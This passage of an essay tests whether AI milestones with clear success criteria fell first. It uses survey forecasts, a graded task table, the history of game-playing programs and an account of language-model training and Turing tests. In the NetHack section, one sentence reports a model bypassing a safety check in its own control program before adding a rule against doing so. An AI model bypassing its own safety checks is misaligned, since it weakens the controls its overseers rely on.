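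Alexander suspects that researchers answer by feel, so a moderately hard task always seems five to ten years away. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved back by three years, half the six years it would have moved if everyone had repeated the same waiting times. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because the tasks that always sound five to ten years away happened to arrive on that schedule.

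Mathematics was an exception to the slippage. The median date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Researchers had changed their minds about mathematics by 2022, before any system came near either standard.

The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues where the earlier ones had used two, and 2,778 authors replied. Grace and colleagues report that 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier compared with 2022 and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. They had added seven new tasks, making 39. The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists the six that researchers expected to take more than ten years:

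- working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a good machine-learning paper (12 years)
- wiring a new house (17 years)
- researching and writing such a paper (19 years)
- proving publishable theorems (22 years)
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years)

All of these except writing a paper have fairly clear criteria. The tasks researchers expected soonest included simple Python programs and the history essay. So by 2023, researchers did not expect tasks with clear criteria to fall first.

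### All 32 tasks in December 2026

Several grades have changed since Levermore assigned his. He marked the history essay as unmet in February 2023, but Alexander counts it as met later that year.

AI systems reached the Putnam milestone in December 2025. The best human score in that year's contest was 110 points out of 120, and the median was 2, according to *LEAP* (2026), a paper on a system for formal proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two AI systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems with proofs in Lean, which would earn the full 120 points, and that a third solved 11. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) dates the public Lean solutions to December 2025. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, proved 10 of the 12 problems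 in Rocq, another language for machine-checked proofs. Several AI systems then got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, according to *hurtling through 2026*. The Putnam milestone came 26 years before the median forecast made in 2016, and about six years before the date by which researchers had given it a 10% chance.

The milestone on publishable theorems is harder to grade. AI now proves new theorems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution* reports that AxiomProver settled open research conjectures, including Fel's conjecture in algebra. But the survey's wording also requires the machine to do this routinely and to generate the theorems itself, so the milestone counts as met only if the grader gives the proving more weight than those two conditions.

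Graders also disagree about the Atari milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* counted it as met by 2022, citing Agent57, a program that outperforms the Atari human benchmark according to its paper's title. That benchmark has 57 games, but the milestone covers all Atari games, and Levermore marked the milestone as unmet.

The table below changes Levermore's grade for a task only where a dated result meets the task's wording. "No change" means that the task keeps its 2023 grade of "not met", not that AI still fails at it. Some of those grades are very likely out of date, including the one for translating as well as a fluent amateur.

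Each task is coded by how clear its success criterion was in 2016. "Automatic" means a clear criterion that a program could apply, such as a game score or an answer key. "Clear" means one that needs human graders, the public's choices or a physical trial. "Fuzzy" means the survey's wording leaves the standard to somebody's judgement.

| Task | Coding | Median forecast in 2016 (years) | Met by February 2023? | December 2026 |
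|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | Automatic | 4.5 | Yes | Met |
| Recognise an object after seeing it once | Automatic | 8 | No | No change |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Automatic | 10 | Yes | Met |
| Beat the best at Go with a human amount of practice | Automatic | 8.5 | No | No change |
| Beat the best at StarCraft II from video of the screen | Automatic | 5 | No | No change |
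| Match a novice at a random game within ten minutes | Automatic | 10 | No | No change |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | Automatic | 4 | No | No change |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Automatic | 10 | No | Disputed |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | Automatic | 5 | No | No change |
| Learn to sort very long lists | Automatic | 5 | Yes | Met |
| Write simple Python programs | Automatic | 10 | Yes | Met |
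| Answer simple factual questions | Automatic | 5 | Yes | Met |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Automatic | 3 | Yes | Met |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | Automatic | 10 | No | No change |
| Read aloud so that experts hear a voice actor | Clear | 10 | No | No change |
| Produce publishable theorems | Clear | 50 | No | Disputed |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Clear | 35 | No | Met, December 2025 |
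| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Clear | 5.5 | No | No change |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | Clear | 10 | No | No change |
| Assemble any Lego set | Clear | 10 | No | No change |
| Compose a Top 40 song | Clear | 10 | No | No change |
| Pass off a song as a given artist's | Clear | 10 | No | No change |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | Clear | 30 | No | No change |
| Translate a newly discovered language | Fuzzy | 20 | No | No change |
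| Translate speech after learning from subtitles | Fuzzy | 10 | No | No change |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | Fuzzy | 7 | No | No change |
| Handle telephone banking | Fuzzy | 6 | No | No change |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | Fuzzy | 10 | Yes | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Fuzzy | 10 | Yes | Met |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | Fuzzy | 10 | Yes | Met |
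| Write a good high-school history essay | Fuzzy | 7 | No | Met, 2023 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | Fuzzy | 10 | Yes | Met |

If the two disputed tasks count as unmet, AI has met 6 of the 14 tasks with an automatic check, 1 of the 9 with a clear criterion but no automatic check, and 5 of the 9 fuzzy tasks. That is 7 of the 23 tasks with clear criteria (30%), compared with 56% of the fuzzy tasks. Counting both disputed tasks as met raises the figure for clear criteria only to 39%.

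The gap runs against the order claim, but it is too small to establish the reverse. If chance alone decided which 12 of the 32 tasks had fallen, at least five of the nine fuzzy tasks would be among those 12 about 18% of the time.

### If the doubtful codings change

Four of the tasks (the two songs, the novel, and reading aloud) are about taste but are judged by a clear external test, either a chart position or a listener's wrong guess. Turing's imitation game is also judged by counting wrong guesses. A reader who thinks the quality of the song or the prose should decide would call all four fuzzy. The rates would then be almost equal, at 7 of 19 for clear tasks and 5 of 13 for fuzzy ones.

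Further changes can favour either side. Theorems and laundry could also count as fuzzy, because "publishable" depends on editors' taste and people may disagree about how neatly a shirt should be folded. Clear tasks would then lead by 41% to 33%. Two of the other fuzzy tasks could then count as clear, because real footage can settle what a scene looks like from a new angle and many open-ended factual questions have a right answer. That would widen the lead to 47% to 23%.

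A critic of the order claim can start from the table and reclassify tasks in the opposite direction. The Python task asks for code that is concise and readable as well as correct, so it could be classified as fuzzy. Programs can score a translation against a reference version, so the three translation tasks could be classified as clear. With those four changes, AI has met 6 of 25 clear tasks and 6 of 7 fuzzy ones.

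The order claim thus holds only if several doubtful cases are all resolved in its favour, so it cannot be a strong regularity. Updating the grades is unlikely to change this. If AI has by now also met five more tasks (amateur-level translation, telephone banking, reading aloud, imitating an artist's song, and recognising an object seen once), the totals would be 10 of 23 clear tasks and 7 of 9 fuzzy ones, which widens the gap.

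The type of output a task requires separates the successes from the failures better than the clarity of its success criteria does. AI has succeeded at eight of the fourteen tasks that end in written words, symbols or code, including the Putnam and the history essay. It has succeeded at one of the ten games and physical tasks, or two if Atari counts. Nobody proposed this division in advance, so it explains the results only after the fact.

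### Which way the forecasts missed

The forecast-error claim fits the results better than the order claim does. By Alexander's dates, four of the five fuzzy milestones came four or five years before the 2016 median, and the fifth, the history essay, came on time. Milestones with clear criteria came both early and late. Poker, factual questions, sorting, and grouping pictures all arrived within a year of the forecast. Transcription came four years early, Python programs five years, and the Putnam 26 years. StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, and laundry were all overdue when Levermore graded them, and Angry Birds had passed the date by which researchers were 90% sure the milestone would be met.

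The researchers therefore predicted fuzzy tasks too late by a fairly steady amount. Among clear tasks, they predicted games and robots too early and mathematics far too late. These errors cover only milestones that have fallen, and the average for fuzzy tasks would shift later if it included those that have not, such as telephone banking, which was already overdue in 2023.

The dates are uncertain. Alexander lists transcription and the new camera angle as done in his table for the 2016 forecasts, but as not done in his table for the 2022 forecasts. Sorting is uncertain for another reason. Under the survey's wording, the system must learn to sort "without being given the form of the solution", and a language model trained on thousands of sorting programs has arguably been given it.

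### Limited practice and neglected games

The game tasks are a poor sample of games, because the survey mostly covered what AI could not yet do. By the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The survey's Go task was therefore to beat the best players after no more games than a person plays in a career. The survey notes that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000. Two other game tasks allow ten or twenty minutes of practice. The program that first made Atari games famous as a test for AI outperformed professional testers on 47% of them, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

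One of the main reasons to expect games to fall early is that a machine can attempt them almost without limit. These three tasks keep the exact score but forbid unlimited attempts, so they are evidence about how much practice a machine needs. They count against the claim that tasks with clear success criteria fell first only if clear criteria are supposed to help without practice.

Even a clear milestone can stay open indefinitely if nobody cares about it. Few laboratories ever made a serious attempt at Angry Birds, perhaps because winning would have brought little fame or money. Survey respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do a task, so Angry Birds may have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. Levermore could grade only what laboratories had publicly done, and he says this probably makes his count too low.

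If we drop the three tasks that limit practice, and assume that laboratories could have won at StarCraft, Angry Birds and all the Atari games if they had tried, AI would have met 10 of 20 clear tasks and 5 of 9 fuzzy ones. Making every allowance for games in this way removes nearly all of the gap, but it does not put the clear tasks ahead.

The standard of performance also differs between tasks. Six tasks require a machine to match or beat the best people in the world or win a major championship: Go, StarCraft, Angry Birds, poker, the Putnam and the five-kilometre race. All six have clear criteria. The best Go player is much easier to identify than the person who best answers questions about chiropractors, so the survey requires only "good answers" for that task. Part of the apparent lead of fuzzy tasks therefore comes from their lower standard.

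A fairer comparison uses only tasks whose standard is ordinary human performance. Five of these have clear success criteria: transcribing speech, recognising an object seen once, folding laundry, and the two games against novices. AI has met the standard for one, transcription. Another five have fuzzy criteria: amateur translation, telephone banking, the history essay, questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves to a layman. AI has met the standard for three of those. But three of the five clear tasks also restrict practice or examples, and the remaining two are too few to support a conclusion.

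### How a task gets onto the list

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) describes the 32 tasks as "relatively well specified AI tasks designed for forecasting". Any survey of this kind needs such tasks, since a vague forecast can never turn out wrong. But the list therefore leaves out most tasks without clear success criteria, such as choosing a research direction, running an organisation or judging whether a safety argument is sound.

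The survey sometimes made a fuzzy skill specific by adding an outside verdict, as with the songs and the novel, which is why the four tasks about taste are so hard to code. Its other fuzzy tasks involve work that an ordinary reader or customer can judge in a few minutes. A teacher can quickly grade a history essay, and someone whose lights dim whenever the microwave starts can usually find out whether the advice they got was right.

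A list that covers only part of the range makes any effect of clarity harder to detect. If AI does very badly on the fuzziest work, comparing chess-like tasks with school essays won't show it. The 56% success rate on fuzzy tasks therefore applies to work that people find easy to judge, and we can't assume it holds for tasks where human judgement is slow, expensive or systematically wrong.

The 2023 additions moved slightly in that direction. A program can largely check three of the seven new tasks: building a website that takes payments, improving a language model's score on a benchmark, and repairing a security flaw. In the task closest to open-ended research, an AI must take a one-sentence question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. The researchers predicted this would take 19 years. Even in this task, a person supplies the question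 and a few reviewers judge the paper, so it doesn't include choosing what to study or the years it can take to learn whether the findings were right.

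## Games: search and self-play against an exact score

The 2016 survey mostly covered games that machines could not yet win, so it left out the victories that made games the standard example of early success. Between 1992 and 2022, programs reached expert level or better at backgammon, checkers, chess, Othello, Go, poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy. The rules of each game determine exactly who won. If a clear criterion alone determined when programs mastered a game, they should have mastered all nine at about the same time.

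### Searching ahead

A program can use an exact win condition without learning anything. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, building a tree of positions. The rules determine the winner at the end of every branch. The program then works backwards, taking the best value for itself on its own turns and the worst on the opponent's. Suppose one move allows replies worth 0.2 and 0.9 to the program, and another allows 0.5 and 0.6. The program chooses the second, because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply worth 0.2.

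This method, called minimax, plays noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess the branches are too long to follow to the end, so the program stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead. A typical formula scores each side's pieces, available moves and control of the centre. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the combination of minimax and an evaluation function to designs by Claude Shannon in 1949 and by Turing soon afterwards. The rules give an exact score only for finished games, so when the search stops earlier, the program's choice of move depends on how good the estimate is.

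Chess programs improved while the criterion for winning stayed the same. Turing worked through his program by hand, at about half an hour a move. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips, with opening moves from grandmasters and an evaluation function that its engineers had tuned on master games. By 2006 programmers had found much better ways to choose which lines to search, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while evaluating only 8 million positions a second.

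### Learning the estimate from finished games

The evaluation function need not come from an expert. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at the start of the 1990s, learned its own by playing against itself. After each move it adjusted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated chance of winning from position s, s′ is the next position, and α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. When the game ends, the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces V(s′).

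Suppose a game passes through position A, then position B, and ends in a win. The estimated value of each position starts at 0.5, and α is 0.1. After the first game, A does not change, because B had the same value, but B rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. After a second identical game, A rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.505 and B to 0.595. With repeated games, the effect of the win spreads back towards the opening one position at a time. TD-Gammon stored its estimates in a neural network, so each adjustment also changed its estimates for similar positions it had never encountered.

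Turing argued that rewards alone could teach a machine little, and the example partly supports this, since two whole games moved the estimate for A by half a percentage point. Self-play compensates by generating many games. Before TD-Gammon, Tesauro wrote Neurogammon, which learned from an expert who supplied the correct evaluation of each position. According to Plaat, TD-Gammon reached the same intermediate standard using only the board position and the results of its own games, and became world class after Tesauro added some hand-made features and a simple search.

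### Guiding the search with a learned policy

Neither method worked well for Go for years. Nobody could write a quick formula for who was ahead, because a stone's influence may not show until the end of the game, and programs built like chess programs stayed at amateur level. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying every move as minimax does. In its basic form, the program plays many random games from a position to the end, scores each one exactly, and uses the average result in place of the missing formula. This made programs much stronger, but they were still much weaker than champions.

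DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. One, the policy, estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move, and the other estimated the chance of winning. *ICPRL* writes out a simple version of the rule that joins them; *ICPRL* (2026) is a paper on physical puzzles, but the rule is the same kind. At each step the search tries the move a with the highest value of

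Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found for move a so far, P(a) is the probability the policy gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The search tries a move early if the policy gives it a high probability, but the move's bonus shrinks with every try, so further tries depend increasingly on Q(a).

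AlphaGo's policy first learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself. It trained its policy to imitate the moves its search selected and its value estimate to predict who won. A better policy made the next search better, which gave the policy better moves to imitate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, with only the rules, and within 24 hours outplayed a champion program in each of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the training needed to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time, at about 44 million games. People could not have judged that many games, but a computer could score each one automatically by applying the rules.

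### Nine games and thirty years

The table gives the date usually cited for each game and the standard the program met. Most estimates of the number of possible positions come from Plaat; the chess figure is a common rough estimate.

| Game | Program and date | Standard met | Possible positions | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | TD-Gammon, 1992 | World-class play | 10²⁰ | No, but dice |
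| Checkers | Chinook, 1994 | World title for people and machines | 10¹⁸ | No |
| Chess | Deep Blue, May 1997 | Match win over the world champion | About 10⁴⁵ | No |
| Othello | Logistello, August 1997 | 6–0 against the world champion | 10²⁸ | No |
| Go | AlphaGo, March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players | 10¹⁷⁰ | No |
| Poker (no-limit hold'em) | Libratus, 2017; Pluribus, 2019 | Wins over top professionals, with two players and then six | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁶¹, by variant | Yes |
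| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, January 2019 | Test-match wins over leading professionals | At least 10¹⁶⁸⁵ | Yes |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 2–0 against the world champion team, with a restricted choice of characters | No standard estimate | Yes |
| Diplomacy | Cicero, 2022 | Top 10% of regular players in an online league | No standard estimate | Secret orders and private talks |

The standards are uneven, and a stricter or looser rule would move several dates. AlphaStar did not beat a world champion, and Cicero's league was far from a championship. The backgammon program BKG beat the reigning world champion in a short match in 1979, but it had lucky dice, so 1992 is the better date for skill.

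Adjustments of this sort do not explain why the computer victory in Go came nineteen years after the one in chess. Both are two-player games with no dice or hidden information, and a simple program can score either one. TD-Gammon showed in 1992 that a neural network could learn a game from the results of its own play, but the approach took another 24 years to reach the top level in Go.

Forecasters misjudged these games in both directions. Chess came decades later than Simon and Newell had predicted, but Go and StarCraft came earlier than expected. In 2016, specialists still thought champion-level Go was at least ten years away. According to *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, the site's users thought shortly before AlphaStar's matches that a StarCraft win over a professional was 18 months away, and they still thought it was six months away when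 the result came out.

### Size and hidden information as predictors

If the games had about equally clear success criteria, something else must explain the order in which they fell, and the obvious candidate is the number of possible positions. Ranking the first five games in the table by this number nearly reproduces the order, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Only two adjacent pairs are swapped. Checkers has fewer positions than backgammon but fell two years later, and Othello has far fewer than chess but fell three months later. Effort probably explains the second swap, since IBM backed Deep Blue with a team and special hardware, while Michael Buro wrote the Othello program Logistello alone.

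Another measure of size, the game tree, predicts the dates less well, with a correlation of 0.3. It counts possible games, roughly the number of moves available per turn raised to the power of the number of turns. Chess, with about 35 moves a turn for 80 turns, comes to 10¹²³. The same calculation gives about 10³³ for checkers, 10⁶⁰ for Othello, 10¹³² for backgammon and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. By this measure backgammon is harder than chess, although it fell five years earlier. The dice enlarge backgammon's tree, but they also make deep search nearly useless for any player, so a program can play very well with a good evaluation function alone.

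Even the number of possible positions predicts the gaps between milestones badly. Go's count has about 125 more zeros than chess's, and Go fell nineteen years after chess, but StarCraft fell only three years after Go with a count roughly 1,500 zeros longer. By then researchers had methods that learn what positions have in common, and the raw count matters much less for those methods than it did for a program that had to search.

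Hidden information accounts for part of the order. All four games with hidden cards, maps or plans fell after Go. In poker the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes, so ordinary minimax does not apply. Poker programs instead play out huge numbers of hands, calculate how much better each alternative would have done (its "regret"), and shift towards the alternatives with the most regret. But hidden information can't explain anything that happened before 2016, and games that have it also tend to be large. The largest variants of two-player no-limit hold'em have nearly as many positions as Go, and Libratus won within a year of AlphaGo.

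A better explanation of the gap between chess and Go is that people could write down a quick way to estimate who is ahead in chess, but not in Go. Counting pieces works well in checkers and chess. It is of limited help in Othello, where Buro used statistical methods to fit more than a million parameters, and no similar estimate worked in Go. This explanation came after the fact, and nobody has a scale for how easily such an estimate can be written. Still, it suggests that a usable measure of progress during a task matters more than a clear result at the end.

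### NetHack: a clear win that beginners never see

NetHack, a dungeon game released in 1987, is the hardest case for the view that an exact score and easy access to practice are enough for AI to master a game. A player must go down through more than 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that a win is easy to detect but so rare that a program rewarded only for winning learns nothing. A program with an 80% chance of surviving each of 50 levels would reach the bottom about once in 70,000 games. With a 50% chance at each level, it would get there about once in 10¹⁵ games.

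A program can learn a two-player game such as Go or backgammon by playing a copy of itself. One side wins almost every game, however badly both play, so even a beginner has wins and losses to learn from. NetHack has no equally weak opponent for a beginner to beat. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, was also hard to learn because, as Metaculus notes, a player needs a long and precise sequence of actions to earn the first point.

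Researchers tried rewarding the game's running score, which starts rising at once. In a 2021 contest, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out that a player can raise the score without limit without leaving the first level, whereas a reward for exploring new ground eventually leads the player to the bottom because the map is finite.

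In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues still called completing NetHack a longstanding challenge. They gave 14 language models a library of ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or escaping danger, but this raised average progress through the game only from 0.7% to 2%. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5, which was well behind the best models of late 2026. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes two games that illustrate how a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, can learn from its mistakes. In the first, it bypassed a safety check in its own control program, prayed at a bad time and died with a score of 576. It then added a rule against bypassing the check, and nine checkpoints later it scored 25,822. Two games don't establish a trend, and a high score is still a poor measure of how close a player is to winning.

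### Angry Birds: a clear score without a way to look ahead

In Angry Birds, players launch birds from a catapult to destroy green pigs. The score is exact, but programs in the annual contest, which began in 2012, lack most of what chess programs rely on. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that they see only screenshots and have no access to the game's physics. Every level is also new to them. In 2017, they had 30 minutes to solve eight levels, according to *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018). Search depends on knowing what each move leads to, but an Angry Birds program has to guess how a tower of blocks will collapse. Jochen Renz, who organised the first contest, contrasted the game with chess by saying that "in Angry Birds you have no idea what will happen" (*In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*, The Leader).

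People were still unbeaten at Angry Birds in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. The best neural-network entrant up to 2018 solved three of eight new levels, according to *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019), and programs that used no neural network did better. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, August 2025) tested 17 general-purpose models on 34 levels. The best model solved 41%, and a person with no special skill solved 65%. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result does not establish what current ones can do.

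Part of what was missing was effort, since no large laboratory worked as hard on the game as on Go. Writing a program to play a game now takes much less human work. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, an interface and an empty file, and left them to write a program that plays it. In StarCraft II, three programs by GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which has unfair advantages. Claude Fable 5's programs had won none. Beating built-in software is a lower standard than beating professionals, but an agent can now attempt a neglected game without a research team.

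### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, tests whether a player can learn a new game quickly. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal, so the grader has an exact criterion that the player doesn't know. The player also can't play millions of practice games. People in the trials attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1% (Chollet, 2026). Scores in ARC Prize's *Results* then rose to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and to 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. The organisers also made the scoring slightly more lenient, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect as marginal, far too small to explain the jump.

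GPT-6 Astra won with little practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and wrote itself compact notes on the rules as it discovered them. Its score depended on memory, at 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between turns and 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. It also had the advantage of fixed rules and definite goals. Even so, success required general ability that earlier models lacked, and that ability arrived within six months, while NetHack, which allows unlimited practice, remained unfinished.

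### Diplomacy

The rules of Diplomacy define the winner exactly, but much of the play is conversation. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their written orders all at once. A player may promise support and then attack. There are no dice, and players rarely do well without allies.

Self-play works less well in Diplomacy than in chess. A chess program that improves by playing itself also improves against people, because a sound move works against any opponent. But copies of a Diplomacy program can develop signals and habits of cooperation that fail with human allies. Training against people avoids this problem but is slow, since every game needs six human players.

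Meta's program Cicero learned to negotiate in the board game Diplomacy from the messages in about 40,000 games that people had played online. It chose its moves with a separate planning method, which also drew on human play. In 2022 it entered 40 games in an online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. An exact score had let programs practise chess and Go without limit, although it could not be used to predict how many years they would take to succeed. Diplomacy also had an exact score, the final count of territory, but that count did not measure the quality of any single message, and Cicero still had to learn to negotiate from human text.

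## Conversation: learning from human text without a check on the answer

Cicero learned to negotiate from the messages of people playing one board game. OpenAI and other laboratories taught language models to converse in much the same way, but from a large share of the text on the internet. No program can decide whether a reply is good. Even so, the public held fluent conversations with ChatGPT in November 2022, three years before any AI matched the best Putnam entrants.

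### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model so that the token the author actually wrote becomes more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens predicted, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the actual token i, given the tokens before it. A model that gave probability 1 to every actual token would score 0.

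In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss and perplexity are calculated. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 1% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average, the loss, is 3.07. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 21.5, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens each time. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 4%, the loss falls to 2.61 and the perplexity to 13.6.

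Nobody has to grade a language model's predictions during training, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. Prediction also avoids the shortage of rewards that worried Turing, since a thousand-token transcript gives about a thousand scored predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Much of that text is conversation, such as interviews, forum threads and film scripts, where replies follow questions. A model predicting the next token can therefore lower its loss by learning how people answer each kind of question, including the facts they mention and the tone they take.

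### From predictor to assistant

A model trained only in this way continues a text, which isn't always what its user wants. When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could respond with similar requests, presumably because lists of exercises are common online.

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy called InstructGPT. They continued training the model on about 13,000 requests paired with good replies written by people. This step, called instruction tuning, still minimises the cross-entropy loss, so it is also imitation.

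Writing good replies is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two replies they prefer. OpenAI's contractors therefore ranked several replies to the same request, and the company trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply y to a request x a number r(x, y), and the difference between two numbers determines a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

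Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The formula gives the same 70% if A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.36 if the rater chose A and 1.20 if the rater chose B. The reward model can represent the raters' disagreement as a probability, unlike a checker that gives one fixed verdict.

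Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y, π(y | x) is the new model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If A and B are the only replies, start out equally likely, and β is 1, the new model gives A 70% of the time, as often as the raters would choose it. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 99.98%, which turns a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the model.

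Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT's extra training used tens of thousands of requests, a tiny amount compared with the text GPT-3 had learned from, so it probably drew out abilities the model had already learned by predicting text. The method worked even though success in conversation was still poorly defined, and raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

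### When machines learned to converse

The earliest claims that a machine had mastered human language rested on weak tests. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. The book met any milestone that required only that a publisher release a book by a machine, but it would hardly have been published if a person had written it. Second Thoughts attributes the early "passes" of the Turing test, which go back to the 1960s, mainly to unqualified judges.

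A contest at the Royal Society in London in June 2014 came closer to Turing's terms. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the 30 judges that it was human, which meets Turing's figure of 30% wrong guesses. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would excuse its poor English and ignorance.

GPT-3 met a different standard in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that readers could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those readers could not question GPT-3. When the engineer Kevin Lacker interviewed it that July, it did well on general knowledge but also told him that his foot had two eyes.

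People usually date useful AI conversation on almost any subject to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That date depends on the public's impression, since there was no test to pass.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run the best-controlled Turing tests. In the first, reported in October 2023, each judge chatted online with one partner and then decided whether it was a person. The best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 41% of games, and real people in 63%. ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed in 27%, and GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, in only 14%. Passing as human is evidently a different ability from being good to talk to. Some judges thought ELIZA was too poor to be a modern AI, so they took it for a person. Preference training had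 given GPT-3.5 a helpful, formal manner that was easy to recognise.

Their March 2025 test followed Turing's three-party design. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then chose which was the person. 126 students and 158 paid online participants completed 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half of them.

| System | Instructions | Judged to be the human |
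|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play a particular character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the models played this character, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance, while the result for Meta's Llama 3.1 did not differ reliably from chance. The judges correctly identified the human in more than three-quarters of games against each of the two comparison systems, ELIZA and GPT-4o, so they were not simply bad at the task, as the judges of earlier contests may have been.

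Turing's 30% is a weak standard, only seven points above ELIZA's score. GPT-4.5 met it even with basic instructions, though judges still usually recognised it as the machine. Its score doubled when it was told how to behave, so it had already learned to write like a casual stranger but did not do so by default.

Five minutes allow only a handful of messages each way. Kurzweil's bet requires two-hour interviews, and it remains open.

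### Conversation or competition mathematics first?

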